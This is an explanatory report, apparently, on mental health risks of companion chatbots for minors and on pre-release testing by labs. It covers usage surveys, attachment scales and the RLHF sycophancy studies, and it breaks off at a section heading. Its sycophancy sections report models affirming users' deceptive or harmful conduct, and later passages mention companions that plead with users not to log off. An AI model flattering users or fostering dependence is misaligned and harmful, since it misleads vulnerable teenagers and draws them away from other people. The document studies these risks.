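# Mental health risks of AI companion chatbots for minors, and whether frontier labs should test for them

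## What companion chatbots are, who uses them, and what pre-release testing means

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. People talk to these systems as friends, romantic partners, confidants and informal therapists, and sometimes just for fun. Some companies sell apps for this purpose, but general assistants such as ChatGPT can fill the same role. Most American teenagers have used some kind of chatbot. Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, researchers have started to measure the effects of heavy use, and state legislators have begun to write rules. Much of the argument is about whether the companies that train the models should have to look for this kind of harm before release, or whether it is enough to respond afterwards.

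### What counts as a companion

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, provides a workable definition. The statute covers any system that people can use in ordinary language, that gives "human-like responses" adapted to what they write, and that is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It says a system might meet those needs by "exhibiting anthropomorphic features", which means seeming human, and by "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

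Because the definition uses the word "capable", it depends on what a chatbot can do rather than on what the company says its product is for or whether a given user has ever treated it as a friend. It has narrow exclusions for bots that serve only for customer service, office work or technical help. It also excludes video-game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex, and smart speakers that neither keep up a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. A general assistant that both fixes spreadsheets and consoles people does not obviously fit any of these exclusions.

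*Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a follow-up bill, first lists the dedicated apps Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, whose makers openly market personas for friendship, romance, mentoring or therapy. Users can usually shape the persona's looks, personality and behaviour, and some apps send unprompted notifications to start a conversation. The analysis also counts ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as possible companions, since many such assistants speak in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter the user. It notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has advertised that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook and Instagram, belongs in the same group.

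*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) concludes from this overlap that safety work should focus on how a system behaves rather than its product category. A general chatbot can become a companion in private, and a tool for teenagers can gradually become intimate if its default settings reward agreement and frequent use.

The overlap matters because minors mostly use general assistants. Pew Research Center figures cited by Neugnot-Cerioli put ChatGPT first among US teenagers at 59%, with Gemini at 23% and Meta AI at 20%. The figures don't show which of these teenagers confide in, but a rule or test that covered only the dedicated apps would miss most of the chatbots that teenagers use.

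### From model to product

Two chatbots that run on the same model can behave very differently, which matters for deciding who should test what.

A companion chatbot is built on a model, a neural network that a company has trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The company then trains it further on human feedback to make it helpful and pleasant to talk to. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. On its own, the model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

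A companion chatbot feels like a particular somebody because of the layers built on top of its language model. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the software places before the user's words, normally out of the user's sight. It usually contains the persona, meaning the chatbot's name, character and backstory. Memory is separate software that saves facts or passages from earlier chats and feeds them back to the model later. The interface is everything else, including the avatar, voice and notifications, as well as any age check or time limits.

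A companion chatbot carries different risks from the model it runs on. If a 14-year-old types that nobody at school will talk to her, a model given only that message will probably offer sympathy and some suggestions. A companion product might run the same model with a system prompt for a devoted boyfriend who never breaks character, a memory file that includes her parents' divorce, and a notification the next morning telling her that he missed her.

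When OpenAI runs ChatGPT, a single company controls all of this. When a smaller firm builds a companion app on a model it rents, control splits:

| Layer | Who controls it when an app rents another company's model |
|---|---|
| Model | The lab, which decides the training, the default manner and most of what the model will refuse |
| System prompt | The app's operator, within the lab's terms of use |
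| Persona | The operator, and often the user, who can customise it |
| Memory | Usually the operator, who decides what to save and when to feed it back |
| Interface | The operator, including age checks, notifications and parental controls |

Because the conversations pass through its servers, the lab can still filter them or cut off an operator that breaks its terms. But the lab seldom knows who the users are, and the operator is more likely to know that a user is 14. If a lab has published its model for download, the operator can also retrain it, and the lab may never learn what happened to it.

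SB 243 applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a chatbot platform available to Californians. Operators must, for example, have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims stresses that this definition reaches well beyond companies that develop chatbots. On a plain reading, OpenAI is an operator when it runs ChatGPT, but a lab that only supplies the model for someone else's app does not seem to be one.

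### How many minors use them, and for what

Researchers have surveyed American minors about chatbots several times since early 2025, and their headline numbers are far apart.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in April and May 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers in the same age range between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Pew's December 2025 report on teenagers and chatbots uses the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the newest results, from a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17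 by the Jed Foundation, a mental health group.

| Survey | Any use | Use for feelings or support, as a share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, ages 13–17 | 72% have used an "AI companion" | 9–12%, for emotional or mental health support |
| McClain and colleagues, ages 13–17 | 64% use a chatbot | 12%, for emotional support or advice |
| Common Sense Media, ages 9–17 | 67% have used a chatbot | About 32%, to discuss feelings or personal problems with any AI |
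| Jed Foundation, via NPR, ages 9–17 | 90% have used a chatbot | Nearly two-thirds, both for schoolwork and as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed |

The top two rows seem to conflict. Companions are a kind of chatbot, yet 72% of teenagers had used a companion, while a few months later only 64% used any chatbot. Sampling may explain part of the gap, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. Pew asked teenagers whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". Common Sense Media asked about companions and, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), defined them as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". It counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way, so a teenager who had once joked around with ChatGPT could truthfully say yes. In the same survey,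 46% said they use companions as a tool or program, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary from California's school boards association (CSBA). The 72% is therefore best read as the share who have tried something that could serve as a companion, rather than the share who have one.

Emotional use is far less common in the two surveys of teenagers, and the figures again depend on small differences in wording. Pew asked whether teenagers had used chatbots to "get emotional support or advice", which sounds like seeking help. Common Sense Media's 2026 survey asked about "discussing your feelings or personal problems", which many more people will admit to, and included a frequency scale. In that survey, 37% of AI users said they had done it, including 14% who do so less than once a month. Another 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all the children surveyed,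 do it weekly or more. When asked whom they would go to first about their feelings, 5% of the children picked a chatbot, 56% a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

The Jed Foundation's two-thirds figure covers an even broader category. One 15-year-old told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would be fine, which is use under stress but also fairly ordinary for a nervous student.

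Education Week (2025) gave the percentages for each purpose in the Common Sense Media survey as shares of companion users, while other summaries set them beside the 72% as if they were shares of all teenagers. If 12% of companion users sought emotional support, that is about 9% of all teenagers, which is why the table gives a range. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people who report mental health struggles use generative AI for mental health support. The match with Pew's 12% is a coincidence, since Pew's figure is a share of all teenagers.

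The 12% of teenagers in Pew's survey who had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and the 11% who discuss their feelings with AI at least weekly, are better starting points for assessing these risks than any figure for "ever used". The United States has a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so even 11% is more than two million teenagers. The true number could be higher. Pew reached teenagers through their parents, and in 449 of 2,067 eligible households the parent would not let Pew contact the teenager. Most parents in the survey (58%) were also not OK with their teenager going to a chatbot for emotional support, and teenagers answering at home may well have known that. The share who had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot also varied widely, from 21% of Black teenagers to 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers.

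Many children use chatbots before they reach the minimum ages that companies set, which are 13 at OpenAI and 18 at Anthropic. In the March 2026 survey, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, and a Common Sense Media survey that NPR covered in October put the share at nearly half. In Britain, Neugnot-Cerioli reports, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 have used one, and 35% say it feels like talking to a friend. The latter share is 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help.

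Adults, like teenagers, use chatbots for emotional support. In February 2026, one in ten US adults did so (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026), as did one in five of those under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

### What testing before release involves

A pre-release evaluation is a test of a model or product before the public can use it. In the simplest kind, testers write a set of prompts, collect the replies and score them against written criteria, such as whether a reply points a suicidal user to a crisis line or encourages a child to keep a secret from her parents. Human experts or a second AI model (an AI grader) can do the scoring. Attachment builds up over many exchanges, so a single reply may reveal little about it. Testers can instead score a whole conversation (a multi-turn test)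 and have another model play a distressed teenager (a simulated user).

What a lab tests matters a great deal. It can test its own chatbot with the system prompt, memory and interface included. For apps that other companies build on its model, it can test the bare model, perhaps with a few made-up personas. A reassuring score for the bare model may not hold once an operator instructs it never to break character.

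Labs report many of these results in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. A poor score in a system card has no automatic consequence. In a separate document, the safety framework, a lab names severe risks and sets the thresholds at which it must act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding the model back. Labs wrote these frameworks mainly for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A lab can therefore test for emotional harm, publish a poor result and release the model without breaking its own policy.

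In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before offering models to the public, according to the California committee's analysts. The tests were meant to catch delusional replies and harmful sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and also to the companies behind Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. The request therefore covers both model developers and companion app companies, but it leaves open who should run the tests when one company's app uses another company's model.

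It is also unclear what a good score would prove. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, by Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that few of the proposed safeguards had been evaluated, and that the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than whether anyone was safer. For example, a filter can be very good at spotting risky messages even if nobody has checked whether the teenagers who wrote them got help.

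## Unhealthy attachment: definitions and hard cases

A lab that wants to test a chatbot for unhealthy attachment first has to decide what counts as unhealthy. Public debate tends to conflate five things: liking a chatbot, feeling attached to it, using it heavily, depending on it emotionally, and getting replies that reinforce delusions or suicidal thoughts. These often occur together, but not always, so a test that detects one can easily miss another.

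### Five things that look alike

Liking a chatbot just means enjoying the conversations. Plenty of people do, and it carries no obvious risk on its own.

Attachment goes further, in that the user cares about the chatbot and would miss it. Psychologists call a one-sided bond parasocial, a term they first used for television viewers who feel they know a presenter. A chatbot answers, so the bond feels mutual, though as far as anyone can show, only the user is attached. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who knew that the companion was "a program" and still worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved after an update changed their companion's personality. Grief like this shows that the bond was strong but not that it was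 harmful, just as grief for a dog doesn't show that the bond with the dog was harmful.

Heavy use describes only quantity, so a student who does all her homework with ChatGPT may be a very heavy user and have no feelings about it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who use chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who felt dependent typically used one several times a day, while the rest typically did so several times a week, but the length of their sessions did not clearly differ. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. By dependence, most of the others seem to have meant that they relied on chatbots for work, study and decisions.

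Emotional dependence is a need for the chatbot that the user struggles to control and that damages other parts of life. A dependent user might be unable to calm down without the chatbot, panic when it is offline, and repeatedly fail to cut back.

A chatbot can reinforce delusions or suicidal thinking without the user being attached to it, because the fault is in its replies. Delusions can grow when a chatbot encourages grandiose or paranoid ideas, as CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* explains. Someone in a manic episode could get such a reply in their first conversation with a chatbot. Attachment may still make things worse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and found that those with stronger signs of attachment were also more likely to have the potential to distort the user's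 beliefs, values or actions.

### Definitions and questionnaires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says emotional dependence involves "intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission", and habits of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

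This resembles a description of an unhealthy romantic relationship, and some of the measures do come from research on human relationships. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, takes the craving questions in its scale from one about close relationships and replaces the partner with AI. "Submission" can apply to chatbots too, since Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions.

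Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, offer a definition that is easier to apply to a transcript. They treat emotional reliance as acceptable in itself and call it overreliance when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They record harm separately to check whether it accompanies overreliance. Of the 114 conversation histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour from their overreliance list and 10.5% contained visible harm.

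The high figure of 63.2% mostly reflects people using companion apps as companions. The list of 14 behaviours includes sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, and these two account for 62% of everything the researchers flagged. Compulsive return to the chatbot was flagged once. It is more revealing that five of the histories contained 61% of all the flagged messages.

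Questionnaires have a similar problem. Nearly all of them have users rate their agreement with statements, and the statements that fit emotional dependence best are about control. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* uses four, including "I find it difficult to stop or limit my conversations with AI" and one about feeling unsettled when the app is unavailable. The AIDep-22, described in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, includes an item on whether the respondent has tried to cut down and never succeeded for long. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on research into problematic internet use for its 20 items, which cover loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, mood changes and negative effects on life.

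Other scales also include items that measure only closeness. The "relationship dependency" section of the LLM-D12, whose items appear in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), includes the statements "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" and "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A user could agree strongly with both and be mentally healthy.

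The scales also have no agreed point at which a high score indicates unhealthy attachment. Neither the eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* nor the one for older adults has a clinical cut-off, so researchers can say that one group scores higher than another but not what share of users is dependent.

The scores also don't match what users say about themselves. In Milton and colleagues' survey, people who felt dependent on chatbots still tended to disagree with the items on the dependence scales. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was the strongest possible disagreement. They may have meant that they depended on chatbots for work, which would help explain the mismatch, but it is still a reason for caution about any study that uses the word "dependence" without saying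 what kind. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many use dependence, addiction and overreliance interchangeably, and that what they measure often differs from what they define. More than half of the studies sampled university students.

### OpenAI's estimate

The best-known estimate of how common the problem is comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that roughly 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.03% of all messages show possible signs of "heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT. OpenAI calls its test category emotional reliance, and its example of a worrying pattern is exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations.

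Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* set the percentages beside ChatGPT's audience of more than 800 million people a week. The arithmetic is:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The share of messages is smaller than the share of users because even these users talk about other things. If they send an average number of messages, roughly one in five of theirs shows the signs (0.03 ÷ 0.15). If they send five times the average, roughly one in 25 does.

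The estimate of 1.2 million could be far too high. OpenAI says that a detector for something this rare must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. A rate of 0.15% means 1,500 flagged users per million. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in a thousand unaffected users, about 1,000 of those flags would be mistaken and about 500 would be real. OpenAI gave no error rates with the estimate, so outsiders can't correct for false alarms.

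The estimate could also be too low. It covers a single week, and many more people may show signs of attachment at some point in a year. It depends on what people type, so it misses a user who has stopped seeing friends and never mentions it. It also leaves out dedicated companion apps, where attachment is presumably more common. The biggest gap for minors is that OpenAI gave no breakdown by age, so the figure can't show how many of the 1.2 million are teenagers.

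OpenAI gave the same 0.15% for users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some users fall into both categories, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate, and Bengio and colleagues were still relying on this one in February 2026. The company warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and tools keep changing. The closest thing to an update comes from Anthropic, whose summary of Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations from December 2025 reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependency in about 1 in 2,500. An example of severe attachment is a user who says "I don't know who I am without you".

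These rates count conversations and OpenAI's count people, so we can't compare them to tell whether the problem has grown. An AI model rated the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. Its ratings were within one step of the human ratings over 95% of the time, but that figure would count a moderate case rated severe as agreement.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a 15-year-old's father has died and she talks to a chatbot every night for a month. She is a heavy user and probably attached. She would also agree that she relies on it to calm down, which is one of the four items on the older adults' scale. But relying heavily on something for a month after a death is ordinary, and nothing so far suggests that she has lost control of her use. Sharma and colleagues would rate her as vulnerable, which they score separately from dependency.

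It would help to know whether she still sleeps, goes to school and talks to her mother, and whether the chats become less frequent. A usage log would show only part of this. If she writes one night that she wants to be with her father, the chatbot's reply matters immediately, however attached she is.

An autistic teenager who rehearses conversations with a chatbot for an hour a day before trying them at school is a different kind of hard case. Knox and colleagues note that even simple voice assistants can serve as assistive technology for autistic adolescents. Yet this benefit would raise his dependency score on the LLM-D12, because one of its dependency items is that the chatbot makes socialising "more engaging and interesting". The rehearsal is practice rather than avoidance if he goes on to have the conversations at school. If he is still rehearsing after six months and speaks to nobody,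 the same hour a day looks much worse, but a transcript of any one session might be identical in both cases.

OpenAI's example of attachment at the expense of real-world relationships hardly fits an isolated adult who has none. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a real case of an isolated, stressed user who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. An update then made the chatbot more distant. The user had known throughout that it wasn't human, but still felt rejected, grieved, and stopped using it.

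This user's reliance and distress would both raise their score on a dependence scale. But almost anyone would be distressed to lose their only company, so the score can't distinguish a person who has lost control from one who has no alternative. Whether the chatbot harmed this user overall depends on what the year would have been like without it.

Most measures would miss the user who is content but has dropped their friends. This user has no cravings, panic or failed attempts to stop, so they would score low on questions about control and distress. They meet only half of the definition of emotional dependence above, since other parts of their life have suffered but there is no struggle. Nguyen and colleagues have a label for users who say they no longer need to talk to other people, but it appeared only five times in their data, and none of the AI models they tested as detectors identified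 any of those instances.

A user's contentment is weak evidence that an attachment is healthy. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Still, an adult may prefer solitude, and a lab has little business overruling that preference. The argument for deferring to the user is much weaker for a 14-year-old, who is still learning how friendships work and can't easily judge what she is giving up. A test for minors should therefore measure whether a chatbot draws them away from other people, as well as whether they seem distressed.

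### Compared with what?

People who worry about companion chatbots usually compare them with friends. They argue that human relationships involve give and take, so a chatbot that needs nothing from the user is a poor substitute. Defenders reply that many lonely people would otherwise have no company at all, and that scrolling alone until four in the morning is no better for them. The disagreement is mostly about facts, and both sides need evidence for their claims.

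The critics need to show that chatbots displace time users would have spent with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The first link was modest, with in-person time lower by 0.17 of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of extra involvement. But the survey measured both at the same time, so the result would look the same if people had lost touch with friends first and then turned to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use.

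The defenders need to show that the alternative to a chatbot is no companionship, and that this would not have changed. Someone with no friends in January might join a club by June, unless a chatbot has eased the loneliness that would have led them to join. Relief after a single conversation can't settle this. It would take a long study comparing isolated people who have a companion chatbot with similar people who don't, ideally assigned at random.

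Most children in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey had a trusted adult or a friend they would go to first about their feelings, so comparing a chatbot with no support at all seems wrong for most minors. Exceptions, such as a teenager with an abusive parent and no friends, may be among the heaviest users. An average for all teenagers is weak evidence of whether chatbots help or harm this group.

Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without it, or worse off than they would be with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is more useful to a lab, which can't give a lonely teenager a friend but can compare two versions of its own model. If one version encourages the bereaved girl to talk to her mother and the other suggests that only the chatbot understands her, the first is better whether or not she has anyone else to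 turn to.

Making a companion more distant can harm users too. An update that made the companion less warm hurt the isolated user with tens of thousands of messages. A lab that makes its model more reserved should also test how the change affects people who already depend on it.

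## How chatbot behaviour encourages attachment

A lonely person can grow attached to almost any chatbot that answers kindly, but some chatbots make this more likely by flattering users, talking like a devoted friend, remembering personal details, replying at any hour, and sometimes pleading with users not to log off. Researchers have measured flattery in detail but have hardly measured constant availability, and most of the people they have studied are adults.

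### Sycophancy and how training rewards it

Nobody has to instruct a chatbot to flatter its users, because training on human approval can teach it to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Roughly, it goes like this:

1. The model writes several replies to the same message.
2. People compare the replies in pairs and pick the better one.
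3. The lab trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every reply a score, and a bigger gap between two scores means that people are more likely to pick the higher one.
4. The lab trains the chatbot to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In the usual version of step 3, the chance that people pick reply A over reply B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). In step 4, ideal training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring replies, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

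Suppose a girl writes that all her friends are against her. Before this training, the model agrees half the time and gently questions the idea half the time. If people pick the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 60% of the time. With β = 5, the odds of agreeing are 1.5^5, or about 7.6 to 1, so it agrees 88% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model. (This assumes that all agreeing replies score the same, and all questioning ones too.)

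Optimising for raters' preferences can also reduce sycophancy, if raters prefer to see the user corrected. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. Replies that went along with the user scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for high scores increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. These results may not carry over to emotional conversations, because a rater can look up a fact but not whether a stranger's friends are really against her.

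*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined a wider range of claims, including moral and personal ones, in three datasets of human choices. The preference for validation was weak. In the dataset where it was strongest, people preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, with no difference in the rest. Excluding ties, the split was about 59 to 41, close to the example above. However, people often chose the more validating reply because the user was right.

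Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, had a worrying exception. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that an AI grader judged invalid, the more validating reply won by 23 percentage points. In a dataset that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values, the more validating reply lost by 2 points. Who the raters are and what instructions they get therefore seem to matter a great deal. Most of this team worked at Meta, which has a commercial interest in chatbots, but the finding isn't especially flattering to the industry, since labs choose which raters' preferences to train on.

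Replacing the human raters with an AI grader doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, and the criteria rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". They then trained a small model on 20 such values. On average, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to cause problems. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

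In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update because it was sycophantic, which showed that the problem can reach a product with hundreds of millions of users. The best-known measurement of how common sycophancy is comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The Stanford team gave 11 models three sets of prompts and counted how often the replies affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

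| Prompts | Models affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | About 87% | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes | 51% | 0%, because the team chose posts that readers had condemned |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 47% | No comparison |

The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or harm. The 49% does not compare how often AI and people endorsed harmful conduct, because the study had no human figure for that. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) applies the 49% to the first two sets of prompts and gives the 47% for harmful conduct separately.

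The 49% also has to mean percentage points, since nothing can be 49% more than zero. The Decoder reports that on everyday advice, the models' rates of affirming users were 38 to 55 points above the human rate of 39%. On average, the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. In one example from Stanford University, a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed "to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

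These rates cover only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the vaguer replies in other ways. The models are also old by now. They include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and were tested between March and August 2025, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Bhattacharjee and colleagues' more recent tests used different prompts and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48% across 14 models, so a lab can evidently train most of it away.

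Sycophancy could encourage attachment by making people want to return to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had 800 adults discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions than those who got a critical one. They were also 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effect on making amends could matter more than the effect on reuse, because a teenager who never makes up with her friends has more need of a chatbot.

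However, the critical version had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, and there was no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from people's dislike of being scolded. The experiment also measured intentions after a single chat, which are very different from emotional dependence.

### A relational style

Warmth and agreement are separate traits in a chatbot. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues varied both the chatbot's tone and its verdict, and a friendly tone had no effect on how far adults thought they were in the right. Tone may still affect how close people feel to a chatbot, which an experiment with adolescents has examined.

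For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Each person read, in random order, two short conversations between a chatbot and a student who complains that a project group ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot speaks in the first person, sympathises and promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the transparent version, it gives similar advice but mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings and talks about students in general. The adolescents chose the chatbot they preferred for themselves, and the parents chose one for their child.

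| | Relational | Transparent | Both equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 adolescents | 66.8% | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| 264 parents | 53.4% | 28.8% | 17.8% |

The table leaves out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, including 27 adolescents who didn't want to talk to either.

On a five-point scale, the adolescents gave the relational chatbot 3.6 for emotional closeness and the transparent one 2.8. They also found the relational chatbot more human-like, likeable and trustworthy, and boys rated it higher than girls did on all of these. It scored 4.3 for helpfulness, compared with 3.9 for the transparent one. This gap wasn't statistically significant, but it was larger than the one for trust, so Kim and colleagues are being generous when they conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful. A more reserved style may make a chatbot somewhat less helpful.

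Parents of adolescents who preferred the relational style rated their family relationships lower than parents of those who preferred the transparent style (46.6 against 51.9). The adolescents who preferred the relational style also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). On these scales, 50 is average and 10 is one standard deviation. Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally. There was no clear difference in parent-reported depressive symptoms.

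Two-thirds of the adolescents who made a choice picked the relational style, so it seems to appeal broadly, and somewhat more to those who are struggling. Kim and colleagues describe it as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but "vulnerable" is a bit strong, because those who preferred it had about average anxiety. The two groups differed because the adolescents who preferred the transparent style, only about 35 of them, were unusually calm.

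None of the adolescents talked to either chatbot in the study, so the results measure first impressions, not attachment. The two versions also differ in several ways. The relational chatbot praises the student and promises lasting support, while the transparent one is rather stiff and refers to what research shows. The experiment therefore doesn't show how adolescents would respond to a chatbot that was warm and also honest about being a machine, which is probably the version a lab would most want to build.

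### Memory, availability and relationships without an end

A chatbot that remembers a user's chemistry test and asks how it went can seem to care about the answer. Memory could plausibly deepen attachment in this way, but the best evidence on memory concerns its effect on sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user before each message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 points in GPT-4o Mini.

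A profile of a different person made little difference, so the models seem to have been responding to who the user was. The effect of the user's own profile shrank to between 2 and 4 points when a long conversation separated it from the message. Real memory systems also hold more fragmentary information than a written profile. Still, a companion may become more agreeable as it stores more about its user, and a test on a new account would miss this.

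Work on constant availability is mostly theoretical. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. Psychologists look for four signs of attachment: people want to stay close to someone, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to cope with the world. De Freitas argues that users show all four towards AI companions, and that companions may even outdo people as objects of attachment because they offer instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. He cites a study of 14 Replika users in which people worked the app into their lunch breaks and bedtime routines.

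It seems right that a chatbot's constant availability encourages attachment. A friend is usually asleep at three in the morning, and may start to lose patience after hearing about the same breakup for a month. Either could push a teenager to cope alone or talk to somebody else. But we can't tell from this argument how much availability adds. That would take an experiment in which some users can reach a companion at any time and others only at certain hours.

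Knox and colleagues propose a framework of 18 potentially harmful traits of AI companions and describe four of them in detail. For each of the four, they suggest possible causes, such as training data, commercial incentives or a badly chosen training goal, and possible harms, such as reduced autonomy or worse human relationships. They present these links as hypotheses for others to test.

One of the four traits is that the relationship has no natural endpoint. Human relationships often fade without anyone being at fault, because people change schools or move away. A companion can persist indefinitely, so the user has to decide to end the relationship, and some Replika users describe guilt at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Knox and colleagues suggest giving the companion a happy reason to leave. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, would grow up, find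 a partner and leave. Some users have reacted badly to mere changes in a companion's personality, and users might object strongly to losing one this way, so a lab would want to try it cautiously.

The framework also includes companions that seem anxious about being left and companions that make users feel protective. Both traits appear in some apps when a user tries to log off.

### Goodbyes and design for engagement

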